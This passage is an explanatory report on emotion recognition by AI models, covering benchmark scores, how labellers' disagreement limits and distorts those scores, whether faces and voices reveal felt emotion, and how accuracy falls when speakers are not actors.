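| Qwen3-Omni | 55.4% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.6% | 72.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.6% | – | 71.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | – | 67.8% | 54.5% |

The MELD column has the most discouraging results. Wu and colleagues used 500 of the 2,610 test utterances. If the sample has the same mix of emotions as the full set, a program that always answers "neutral" would score about 48%. With 500 utterances, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K2.6 are indistinguishable from that program on accuracy, and GPT-5.6 Luna scores below it. The models may still identify more of the rare emotions, because the program identifies none.

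The general models do much better on acted speech. Gemini 3.5 Flash came within about one point of UEmo-D1 on IEMOCAP. On CREMA-D, a set of short clips performed by actors, it scored 71.6% and UEmo-D1 scored 62.2% when both had sound and video.

Training on the same kind of data explains much of UEmo-D1's lead. When Wu and colleagues retrained it without any conversation datasets, its accuracy on the conversation tests fell from 77.6% to 67.5%, below Qwen3-Omni's 71.7%. They had kept the test clips out of the original training data, but that data included other clips from the same sitcom, labeled by the same three annotators, so the model learned where they drew the line between, say, joy and neutral. A company that trains a system on some of its own labeled calls could hope for a similar gain, while one that buys a finished product can expect results closer to those of models that weren't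 trained on similar data.

Longer reasoning does not reliably improve scores. On EmoBench-M, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.3 and its "thinking" version 60.6, while the open model Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 60.1 to 53.9 with reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested did better when they chose an option immediately. Zhang and colleagues found that models with longer answers tended to score higher, but they were comparing different models, and the better ones may simply write more. Reasoning also slows responses. OneEmo, a model built for emotion tasks, took 6.9 seconds per conversation clip with reasoning and 4.1 seconds without, a difference that would matter for a robot that has to reply.

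These results leave out the strongest current models. Wu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help prepare their data but did not test it, and the Google model they tested was a Flash model. Since Gemini 3.0 Pro beat 3.0 Flash by five points on EmoBench-M, the best models available now may well score higher than those in the table.

### Differences between the tests

The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 36.3% on MME-Emotion and 62.3 on EmoBench-M. Most of the rise from the best score on MME-Emotion (39.3%) to the best on EmoBench-M (70.5) is therefore due to the change of test, and a smaller part to progress. Several choices in how the tests are designed and run produce such gaps.

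Papers that report accuracy on IEMOCAP may use four emotions or six, and a score of 74% with four is a weaker result than 74% with six. CLEAR does worst on happy, frustrated and angry. The four-emotion list usually leaves out "frustrated" and counts "excited" as "happy", which removes some of the hardest distinctions. Random guessing also scores 25% with four emotions, compared with 17% with six.

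**Choosing settings on the test data.** Marín and colleagues tuned their system on IEMOCAP's test session, while Zhu and colleagues set aside 646 utterances from the first four sessions for tuning. Tuning on the test session can inflate the reported score. If a team trains 20 equally good versions whose scores on the test session have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, as CMERC's did, the best will score about 1.7 points above the average by luck alone. That is more than the gain many papers report.

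Hu and colleagues asked three graduate students with experience in the field to label every candidate clip for EmoBench-M, and kept a clip only if the students' majority label matched the original one. This prevents models from being marked wrong because of careless labels, but it also removes utterances that people find ambiguous. Call centres have to handle those too, so accuracy on EmoBench-M is likely to overstate accuracy on unfiltered speech of the same kind.

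When more than 500 clips remained for a task, Hu and colleagues also made the test harder by deleting clips at random from the most common label until 500 were left. On MELD this presumably removed many neutral utterances, so answering "neutral" helps a model less than it would on the full test set.

The team concludes that models remain well below human level, but its text and tables give no measured human score. Such a score would also be hard to interpret, because the team kept only the clips on which the majority answer of the three students matched the reference label.

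Six of the ten conversation tests in the UEmo-D1 comparison are yes-or-no questions about one emotion, such as whether a speaker in a CMU-MOSEI video sounds afraid. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the questions about fear and disgust, but these emotions are rare, so answering "no" is usually right. The yes-or-no tests raise GPT-5.6 Luna's overall conversation score to 67.8%. It averages 79% on them but 35.4% on MELD, which covers seven emotions.

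Wu and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 Luna on audio, so they gave it the score of random guessing for that group. This lowered its average over the six groups to 54.5%, nearly eight points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. Over the other five groups, Luna averages 61.9% and Gemini 64.0%, a gap of about two points. In E3mo-Bench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received video without sound, so their scores don't measure how well they recognize emotion in a voice.

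Wu and colleagues moved the first answer option to the end of the list and changed nothing else. The accuracy of Nano-EmoX, a small model trained for emotion tasks, fell from 54.6% to 25.2% on the conversation tests. OneEmo's accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points across all six groups, while UEmo-D1, which was trained on shuffled options, lost no accuracy. A model that relies on answer position can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another that uses the same clips.

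**Overlap with earlier training.** Marín and colleagues warn that the developers of emotion2vec, the speech network used in their study, have not disclosed exactly which emotion recordings they trained it on, so the training data may include parts of IEMOCAP or MELD. CLEAR uses a network from the same family, so the same doubt applies to its scores. For E3mo-Bench, GPT-5.4 combined machine-written notes into the first draft of the emotion labels for most of the videos. People checked those labels afterwards, but helping to draft them gave GPT-5.4 an advantage on the benchmark, and it had the highest score for naming emotions in its own words.

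## What do the labels record, and how often do people agree on them?

A score on MELD measures how closely a system's answers match labels chosen by three graduate students. The score's usefulness depends on how often those students agreed with each other and whether a label that describes how someone comes across also describes how that person feels.

### From votes to a label

Each dataset turns several opinions into one label by voting, but the rules differ. Three people judged each turn of IEMOCAP, and they could pick more than one emotion if a turn seemed mixed. The emotion with the most votes became the label, and a tie for first left the turn without one. Busso and colleagues report that 74.6% of the 10,039 turns got a label. In one scene, a woman is about to tell a friend that she is engaged, and he says "Oh, no way." One labeller chose happy, another surprised and the third excited.

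Each utterance in MELD got the label that at least two of its three labellers chose. Poria and colleagues found 89 utterances for which all three labellers chose different labels, and removed the 11 dialogues that contained them. One of these utterances was "Or, call an ambulance", which one labeller marked as anger, another as surprise and the third as neutral.

At least five people label each clip in MSP-Podcast, and the clip gets the emotion chosen most often. Two votes out of five are enough if the other three people each choose a different emotion. A clip with two votes for anger, two for sadness and one for neutral goes into a class called "no agreement". That class holds 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, or 18%, according to Busso and colleagues.

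### How often labellers agree

The plain share of cases on which two people agree is misleading when one label is very common. If two people labelled MELD at random, each using the labels in the proportions of the final dataset, they would still agree on about 28% of the utterances, mostly because both often answered "neutral". Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

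A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The original papers report these values for emotion categories:

| Dataset | What the figure covers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | All turns | 0.27 |
| IEMOCAP | Only turns that got a label | 0.40 |
| IEMOCAP | Only turns that got a label, with similar and rare emotions merged | 0.48 |
| MELD | Overall figure | 0.43 |
| MSP-Podcast | All clips | 0.41 |
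| MSP-Podcast | Test set without preselection for emotion | 0.29 |
| MSP-Podcast | Test set with equal numbers of each emotion | 0.51 |

Later papers quote different agreement figures for IEMOCAP without saying which turns they cover. The figure for the whole collection is 0.27. Poria and colleagues compared MELD's 0.43 with an IEMOCAP figure of 0.40, which leaves out the turns that people found hardest to label. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives 0.48, which leaves out the same turns and counts happiness and excitement as one emotion.

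MELD's kappa implies more disagreement than the 89 deleted utterances suggest. With chance agreement of 28%, a kappa of 0.43 means that two labellers chose the same emotion about 59% of the time. All three possible pairs of labellers agree on a unanimous utterance, but only one pair agrees on a two-to-one split. Since almost no utterance had three different answers, 59% agreement requires roughly 39% of the utterances to be unanimous and 60% to be two-to-one splits (0.39 + 0.60 / 3 = 0.59). This is an estimate, because the final labels only approximate the mix of individual votes. If it is about right, most of MELD's labels were chosen by only two of the three students.

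Kappa depends on which clips are chosen, as the two MSP-Podcast test sets show. Busso and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.29 to the large share of neutral speech, which they consider more uncertain. Part of the gap between the two sets comes from the kappa formula, because a common label raises chance agreement. If two people agree on 60% of clips, kappa is 0.54 when eight emotions are equally common and 0.44 with MELD's mix. The balanced set also contains no clips from the "no agreement" class, and leaving such clips out raised IEMOCAP's kappa from 0.27 to 0.40.

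Better labellers agree more often. The 2022 paper gives a kappa of 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast. In 2021 the team noticed that some crowd workers were probably bots, because they had submitted whole batches of random answers or batches with every clip marked "happy". The team removed 430 workers and 44,968 annotations and had students at their university label those clips again. In the end, 75 students supplied about two-thirds of the 1.4 million annotations.

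The way the team managed the students may also have raised agreement. Each student got a weekly report ranking their agreement with the others. Those below a threshold had to relabel clips on which they had differed from a consistent group, and then saw the group's answers. This reduces carelessness, but it also teaches people to hear emotion the way their colleagues do. A higher kappa after such training means the labels are more consistent, which helps in training software, but not necessarily closer to what the speakers felt.

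Psychological training doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *EMONET-VOICE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) recruited six people with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology to judge 12,600 clips of synthetic speech. A voice model had performed texts written to evoke one of 40 emotions, and each judge rated how strongly one named emotion was present, from 0 to 2. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters that reaches 1 when they match, was only 0.14. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the low score to the fine distinctions between 40 emotions and defend the quality of the annotation. The score could also be low because the synthetic voice often failed to perform the emotion clearly, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

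Some of the disagreement disappears when people can give several answers. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), three outside annotators labelled customer-service dialogues. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. This figure isn't comparable with the kappas above because annotators could mark more than one emotion in a message and overlapping answers received partial credit.

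In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) took 200 utterances from each of four older datasets, including MELD and IEMOCAP, and had four people relabel each one. Counting the original label as a fifth, at least four of the five labels agreed for only 35% of the utterances, most of them neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness appeared mainly among the utterances on which three or fewer agreed. The team chose the sample to include every emotion, so the 35% may not hold for the datasets as a whole. The kappas they report for MELD and IEMOCAP, 0.43 and 0.27, are identical to those in the original papers, so they provide only weak independent confirmation.

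The finding about rare emotions helps explain why even CLEAR does much worse on fearful lines in MELD than on neutral ones. Fear is rare in the training data, and people also disagree about which lines are fearful. More training examples labelled in the same way would address the rarity but not the disagreement.

### What happens to the cases people disagree on

Most researchers leave out clips without an agreed label when training and testing systems. The public challenges on MSP-Podcast use the balanced test set, which has no "no agreement" clips. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, who won the part of the 2025 challenge on valence, arousal and dominance, confirm this exclusion in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). Challenge scores therefore don't measure performance on nearly a fifth of the clips collected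 for MSP-Podcast. EmoBench-M filters its clips even more strictly, as described in the previous section.

Results on Emozionalmente, a collection of acted Italian speech, show how much this affects scores. The collection contains 6,902 clips of 431 speakers performing seven emotions, and five listeners judged each clip. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the listeners' most frequent answer for each clip, then grouped the test clips by how much the listeners agreed.

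| Votes on the test clip | Clips | Classifier matched the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| All five listeners agreed | 381 | 92.3% |
| One emotion led with only two votes | 82 | 44.0% |
| Two emotions tied for first place | 145 | 48.4% |

When two emotions tied as the listeners' top choice for a clip, a fixed rule picked one as the label. A classifier that chose the other was marked wrong, even though just as many listeners had chosen that emotion. Deleting the 145 tied clips would raise the score without any change to the software, but a call centre's software has to process whatever the caller says, including speech that listeners would disagree about.

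The excluded clips are also useful for training. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained a system to predict valence, arousal and dominance with and without the clips that had no agreed emotion or an emotion outside the list, which make up 22% of the training set. Leaving them out lowered the average concordance correlation from 0.6588 to 0.6579, and leaving out clips with a clear label instead lowered it to 0.6581. Both differences are tiny, but they suggest that ambiguous clips are about as informative as clear ones for these scales.

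### The ceiling that disagreement puts on scores

If some reference labels are wrong, even a perfect system will score below 100%. Suppose an utterance is truly either angry or neutral, both are equally common, and each of three labellers independently picks the right one 70% of the time.

probability that all three are right = 0.7³ = 0.343

probability that exactly two are right = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

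probability that the majority is right = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The reference label is right 78% of the time. A system that was always right would therefore disagree with 22% of the labels and score 78%. The ceiling rises quickly with better labellers and more slowly with extra ones:

| Each labeller is right | Kappa between two labellers | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
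|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The table can't convert the published kappas into ceilings, because real datasets have more than two emotions and labellers' mistakes are not independent. Emozionalmente provides a check, because the researchers know which emotion each speaker was trying to perform. Giordano and colleagues report that single listeners named that emotion 66.4% of the time, while the most frequent answer among five listeners matched it for 79.1% of the clips. If listeners erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other six emotions, the most frequent answer would match for about 92% of the clips, which is about twice the actual gain over single listeners.

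The shortfall arises because listeners tend to make the same mistakes. They confused fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness far more often than other pairs, and some clips misled most of the panel. The panel recognised 92% of neutral clips, the highest share, and 67% of fear clips, the lowest. Adding listeners corrects random mistakes, but if a speaker's fear sounds like sadness, fifty listeners will probably hear sadness too.

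Shared mistakes also allow a system to score above the ceiling. A model trained on the same labellers can learn that they tend to mark a certain tone as sad and copy them, even when they are wrong. UEmo-D1 benefited in this way from training on other clips with MELD's labels. In Emozionalmente, the best classifier trained on the intended emotions recovered them with an average recall of 82.5%, compared with 79.1% for the listeners together. The classifier had learned from thousands of labelled performances, while the listeners relied on their ordinary experience of voices. It is therefore better than people at guessing which emotion an Italian speaker was told to act, but that may be of little use with people who aren't acting.

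The best trained systems seem to predict the majority label about as well as an individual labeller on IEMOCAP, and somewhat less well on MELD. In IEMOCAP, labellers matched the final label 72% of the time on average across ten emotions. They labelled anger as frustration in 17% of cases and happiness as excitement in 18%. For MELD, the estimate of unanimous and split votes implies that each labeller matched the final label on about 80% of utterances. Both figures are inflated because each labeller's own vote helped decide the final label. The best systems have weighted F1 scores of about 77% on IEMOCAP and 70% to 72% on MELD, though weighted F1 is not the same measure as the labellers' match rate.

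Part of the remaining error on the benchmarks comes from the labels, so a higher score may only mean that a model copies a few labellers' habits more closely. Disagreement between labellers doesn't fully explain the errors of the general-purpose models, however, because their accuracy on MELD was far below a single labeller's.

All of this assumes that each utterance has a right answer. An acted clip has one, in the sense that the speaker was told which emotion to portray. "Oh, no way" may not, because a person can be surprised and excited at once. In that case, the label would depend on which three people were asked, and the 22% in the worked example would reflect chance in the choice of panel. Two such panels would give the same label only 66% of the time (0.784² + 0.216²). Researchers could measure this agreement directly by having a second panel label the same clips, without deciding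 whether a right answer exists.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

One alternative to a single label is to keep all the votes and ask the system to predict them. If three listeners choose joy and two choose surprise, the target is 60% joy and 40% surprise. Researchers can then score the system's probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between prediction and target:

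| System's output | With the single label "joy" | Brier score against the votes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% joy | Right | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
| 55% joy, 45% surprise | Right | 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 |
| 45% joy, 55% surprise | Wrong | 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 |
| 100% surprise | Wrong | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The third system describes the listeners' judgments much better than the first, but it is wrong when scored against the single label. This matters to a business, which might reasonably respond differently to a caller whom everyone hears as angry than to one whom two people in five hear as angry.

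Giordano and colleagues tested this on Emozionalmente, keeping the speech models, clips and simple classifiers the same. Training on the vote shares didn't materially change how often the classifier's top choice matched the panel's, but it brought the classifier's probabilities substantially closer to the actual votes, especially for ambiguous clips. The accuracy and F1 scores that most papers report don't show this gain. The experiment used only one collection of acted speech, and the team trained only small networks on top of the large speech models, which they left unchanged.

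Training on vote shares also uses data that majority voting throws away. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, used this method to keep the 15,932 training clips without a consensus, 19% of the total. Their system had a macro F1 above 41% on the balanced MSP-Podcast test and placed among the top three teams. This shows that the method can be competitive, but they didn't publish a comparison with the same system trained on single labels, so it's unknown whether training on vote shares improved the score.

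Without training, general-purpose language models are poor at reproducing the spread of emotion labels that people give. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. In the full collection, the labellers agreed completely on only 13.6% of comments. Four models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, labelled each comment 40 times, and the study compared the spread of their answers with the spread of the human labels. On a scale from 0 (identical spreads) to 1 (no overlap), the four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the same collection, scored 0.30.

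The models were also unsure about different comments from the ones people disagreed on. The rank correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four general models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. The general models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and did worst on approval and realisation, which depend on context. Adjusting their outputs afterwards reduced the distance by up to 14%, but they were still well behind RoBERTa.

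The comparison is limited because all four models are small or inexpensive, and asking one model the same question 40 times differs from asking 40 people. The team also drew its comments from the whole collection, so some of them may have been in RoBERTa's training data. Even so, developers have reason not to treat a model's switching between two answers as a sign that people would be split between them too.

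Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose a more lenient test, which counts an answer as correct if it matches at least one of the five human labels. Eight language models scored between 79% and 93% on their MELD sample. LLaMA-70B reached 84%, compared with a weighted F1 of 63% against the single labels of the full test set. Their test is too generous to show how good the models are. If the five people chose three different emotions, a random guess among seven would be right 43% of the time, and a system gets full credit for matching one person's mistake. Even on this test, the models' errors were concentrated on fear and disgust.

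Vote shares from five people are imprecise. If 80% of all listeners would hear joy in a clip, a panel of five will still split three to two about 20% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that five labels are too few to determine the true spread, and they randomly dropped some votes during training to keep the system from relying on the exact proportions. Collecting more votes costs money, and the four datasets that dominate the field were built for single labels, although IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast also keep the individual votes.

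### From perceived emotion to felt emotion

Even a model that predicted the votes perfectly would only be predicting what listeners perceive. Emozionalmente records the emotion each speaker was told to express and the emotion listeners perceived, but not what the speakers felt. IEMOCAP has some evidence from the speakers themselves, because six of its ten actors watched and labelled recordings of their own improvised scenes, using the same software and list of emotions as the outside labellers.

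The actors matched the outside majority on 60% of turns, and the outsiders matched it on 79%. This comparison favours the outsiders because their own votes made up the majority. *The expression and perception of emotions* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) therefore used a fairer test, calculating kappa without one person's labels and then again with them. Adding any of the six actors lowered agreement, while adding an outsider raised it in four of six cases. The actors chose "other" for 9.6% of turns, against 1.4% for the outsiders, and wrote in words such as "irritation" and "curious".

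The two groups differed less on numerical scales. The actors' ratings of valence, arousal and dominance were about as close to the outsiders' ratings as the outsiders' were to each other, with no significant difference. The main discrepancy was that the actors required a stronger feeling before they would apply an emotion word to themselves. They gave more neutral ratings to turns that the outsiders called happy, angry or excited, and when an actor did call a turn angry, the ratings were more extreme.

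This implies that a machine trained on outsiders' labels will label speakers as angry or excited when they would describe themselves as only mildly moved. Its valence and arousal scores should be closer to the speakers' own view than its emotion categories are. The evidence is thin, because it comes from six actors who knew the purpose of the recording and were judging a performance. Busso and Narayanan add that people may be unaware of their own inner state, so a self-report is also an imperfect record of felt emotion.

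### Do faces reveal what people feel?

Psychologists have debated this for decades, mostly about faces. The best-known critique is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They argue that a facial configuration, such as a scowl, can reveal an emotion only if four conditions hold:

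- Reliability: people who feel the emotion usually make the face.
- Specificity: people seldom make the face when they don't feel the emotion.
- Generalisability: the link holds across cultures, situations and individuals.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really was in that emotional state.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. But they found that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, between situations, and between people in the same situation. The same face can accompany several emotions, and a person who scowls may just be concentrating. They also object to common experiments in which people match photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. High scores in these experiments show that people share an idea of what an angry face looks like, but they don't measure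 how often angry people look like that.

The first two conditions correspond to measures from the first section. Poor reliability lowers a face-reading system's recall for the felt emotion, because many angry people won't scowl. Poor specificity lowers its precision, because some people who scowl aren't angry. Neither problem would show up on a benchmark that uses observers' labels. If the labellers and the software both label a concentrating person's scowl as anger, the benchmark counts the answer as correct. The score could rise to 100% without the system becoming any more accurate about feelings.

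Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols tested the first condition in a 2021 meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They pooled studies that recorded people's faces while they experienced one of the six emotions. On average, the complete predicted expression appeared in about 13% of cases, and a complete or partial one in about 23%. In studies that measured intensity, the correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was about 0.30, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. Amusement was much more closely linked to its expression than the other emotions were.

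Taken at face value, these averages mean that a system that looks only for the textbook expression, and never misses it, would find between one in eight and one in four of the people who have the emotion. This limit doesn't apply directly to a system that also uses words and voice, or that has learned subtler facial cues. A caller who says he is furious about his bill gives stronger evidence than a scowl would, and telephone systems have no faces to read. Many of the pooled studies also evoked emotion in a laboratory, for example with film clips, and those feelings may be weaker than in a real quarrel.

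Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea of universal expressions, attributed missing expressions to display rules long before these reviews. Display rules are learned social conventions about when to show, hide or fake an emotion. In an experiment he published in 1972, Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films. The two groups made similar faces when alone, but the Japanese students more often covered their reactions with a smile when an experimenter was in the room. In Ekman's view, feelings and facial expressions are linked, but social pressure interferes with the link.

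The argument defends the theory better than it defends automated emotion recognition. Display rules are common in customer service, where agents smile because their employer requires it and many customers stay polite while annoyed. If Ekman is right, a system in a call centre or a shop mostly picks up managed expressions. A robot alone with its owner at home might pick up more unmanaged ones, unless people also manage their expressions around robots.

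Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, psychologists who defend the informative value of expressions, object that Barrett and colleagues tested too simple a theory. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Keltner and two co-authors argue that people express dozens of emotions, including embarrassment, sympathy and triumph, through combinations of face, body and voice. If they are right, evidence against six fixed facial expressions is not evidence against expression in general. Their argument supports designing systems that combine several modalities and avoid short lists of labels. A system that infers anger from a scowl and has only six output labels has little support from either side of the debate.

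In a follow-up study, *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 16 kinds of facial expression and ran it on about six million videos from 144 countries. Other software identified the context of each video, such as a wedding, a sports event or fireworks. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. People in different regions therefore appear to use facial expressions in broadly similar situations.

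Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so the study can't show whether the network's labels match their emotions. In a commentary published with it, Barrett pointed out that the network had learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, so its output shows how those raters would label the faces. The result does support the claim that a machine trained on observers' labels can provide information about the kind of situation people are in, when its output is averaged over many of them. But readings of individual faces can be unreliable even when the average pattern across six million videos is strong, which matters because a robot or a call router acts on one person at a time.

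The two camps disagree more about theory than about machines. Neither holds that a single frame of a face is enough to establish what somebody feels, and both expect context, voice and behaviour to help. They differ on whether richer data would eventually make felt emotion readable. Ekman's and Keltner's positions imply that it should, at least when people aren't hiding their feelings. Barrett's implies that much of the variation would remain, because people express the same emotion differently from one occasion to the next.

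For some uses, perceived emotion is the right target. A person answering the telephone has only the caller's words and voice to go on, and responds to how the caller sounds. Software that predicts what most listeners would hear could help a trainee notice that a customer sounds upset, or stop a robot from replying cheerfully to a sad voice. Giordano and colleagues make a similar distinction between an archive that might index how an actor performed a line and a search tool that might look for clips listeners will hear as sad.

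The evidence best supports an output such as "most listeners would hear anger here". Support is weaker for "this customer is angry" and weakest for a claim to detect hidden feelings, because the people who labelled the training data could perceive only what the speaker let them see and hear.

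## How much accuracy is lost when the speakers are not actors?

Most of the scores so far come from actors, in a laboratory or a sitcom. Recognisers do worse with speakers who are not actors, but the measured loss ranges from about four percentage points to more than fifty, depending on the test and the metric. Most of these comparisons also change the microphone, the list of emotions or the labellers, so it is uncertain how much of the loss comes from the change of speakers.

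### Why acted emotion is easier to recognise

Actors exaggerate the vocal cues to emotion. *MAJIC* (Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) compared professional actors with 20 untrained people. Across emotions, the actors' voices covered a much wider range of pitch and of jitter, the small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords. The resonances of the vocal tract also formed a distinct pattern for each emotion in the actors, but these patterns overlapped heavily in the untrained speakers. Software that uses such cues to tell anger from sadness therefore has less information when an ordinary person speaks.

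Acted datasets also often use the same sentences for every emotion, so only the voice can reveal which emotion is meant. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having Qwen2-Audio, an open audio model, write out the words before naming the emotion. This lowered macro F1 on 22 of 28 acted datasets, by 47 points on one of them, and raised it on six of seven collections from podcasts, talk shows, television and online media. (Audio Flamingo 3, the other model tested, did worse with the transcript on all seven.) A developer who tunes a system on acted sentences may therefore teach it to neglect the words, which were the most informative signal in most of the conversation tests.

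Actors usually record in quiet rooms and perform each emotion about equally often. Real conversation has background noise and interruptions, and its long neutral stretches leave developers with few examples of some emotions. Feng and colleagues counted 29,243 neutral clips and 1,120 fearful ones in the training set for a 2025 competition on podcast speech, even though the corpus team had searched for emotional speech. Training on such data rewards a system for answering "neutral" when it is unsure about a mildly worried speaker, because that answer is usually right.

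### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, held at the speech research conference Interspeech. The organisers wanted to move beyond controlled recordings and kept the test speakers out of the training data. Teams had to assign one of eight emotions to each clip from MSP-Podcast, and the organisers ranked them by macro F1 on the balanced test set.

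The table gives some of the results. Its figures for the baseline and the Abhinaya system come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Speech Emotion Recognition on Naturalistic Conditions Challenge balanced (test)* (2026), which also lists an Abhinaya variant at 44.0%.

| System | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 2.8% |
| Organisers' baseline | 32.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | above 41% |
| Abhinaya | 41.8% |
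| MEDUSA (winner) | 43.2% |

The winner's accuracy was also 43.2%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached about 35%, according to Feng and colleagues, so progress has been quick. CLEAR's macro F1 of 76.4% on IEMOCAP is not directly comparable, because CLEAR chose among six emotions and could use the speaker's face and up to ten earlier turns.

A better comparison is the agreement between listeners, whose kappa on this test set was 0.51. If they used the eight emotions about equally often, two of them chose the same emotion for roughly 57% of the clips (0.51 × 0.875 + 0.125), and each would have matched the majority label more often than that. The winning system was well below this level, so disagreement between listeners cannot explain all of its errors.

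The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), uses 14 models. Each merges two or three large pretrained networks, and most use both the audio and an automatic transcript. The team trained every model on the whole training set, then on subsets with equal numbers of examples of each emotion, and finally trained a small layer to combine the 14 predictions.

They also removed one component at a time from four of the models. Replacing the listeners' vote shares with single labels lowered average macro F1 the most, from 42.1% to 38.9%, with individual models losing between 0.3 and 5.0 points. The drop is direct evidence that vote shares help on natural speech, which the entry by Feng and colleagues could not provide. Merging the inputs only at the end, instead of at several stages, lowered the average to 39.6%.

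On the team's held-out clips, the best single model reached 44.0% accuracy and all 14 models combined reached 47.2%. The team scored four points lower on the official test, probably partly because they had used the held-out clips to choose their models.

Top teams disagreed about which speech network to build on. Feng and colleagues did slightly better with Whisper than with WavLM, while MEDUSA's best models all used WavLM. The strongest entries combined sound and text, which Naini and colleagues single out as effective. Abhinaya also combines them, using five models, of which two work from sound, two from the transcript and one from both (Dutta, 2026, *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*).

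Some gains in accuracy came from better recognition of common emotions. *Lessons Learnt* (Tzeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to clips the model classifies poorly. On an unbalanced test set, accuracy was 59.2% with focal loss and 48.7% with the more usual method, which gives more weight to rare emotions. Macro F1 was 33.8% with both. Tzeng and colleagues credit focal loss with better recognition of rare emotions, but if that were the main effect, macro F1 should have risen.

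### Untrained speakers and clinic patients

Srivastava and colleagues ran two existing methods on actors' speech and on their own recordings of 20 non-actors:

| Method | Actors | Non-actors |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech recogniser for emotion | 85% | 65% |
| Audio recognition plus a language model that reads the words | 88% | 44% |

The larger fall may have happened because the participants spoke some phrases, such as "This is unbelievable", in every emotion, and a method that depends on the words cannot tell the emotions apart in those phrases. The team also recorded the non-actors itself, so the sentences and equipment probably differed from those in the actors' recordings.

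These people, too, performed emotions on request, with lines like "Stop interrupting me!" *MAJIC* notes in a footnote that prompted expressions are not fully natural behaviour. The experiment therefore compares skilled acting with unskilled acting. A customer trying to stay polite would probably be harder to read than a volunteer trying to sound angry.

Adapting the software to the individual recovered some of the loss. The team trained each system on the other participants and then on 20% of the test person's own recordings. The pretrained network emotion2vec then reached an F1 of 65.2%, and a simpler classifier using traditional measurements such as pitch and loudness reached 72.1%. Adding motion sensors worn by the jaw raised F1 to 91%. The audio-only system needed about 24 minutes of a person's speech to pass 90%, and the system with jaw sensors needed two minutes. A companion robot is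 around the same few people every day and could collect that much speech, though someone would still need to label it. A call centre usually records too little speech from each caller.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three free recognisers, emotion2vec+, SenseVoice and FunASR, on real consultations recorded at a hospital in Shenzhen. The test used one utterance each from 31 patients and 34 family members. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of 55% to 62% and a "weighted" accuracy of about 24%. The gap between these figures comes from the change of measure and doesn't show how much accuracy is lost outside acted speech, because the study didn't run the recognisers on acted speech.

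SenseVoice's results by emotion explain the two figures:

| Reference label | Utterances | Found by SenseVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 37 |
| Sad | 9 | 0 |
| Happy | 6 | 3 |
| Fear | 5 | 0 |
| Surprised | 4 | 0 |
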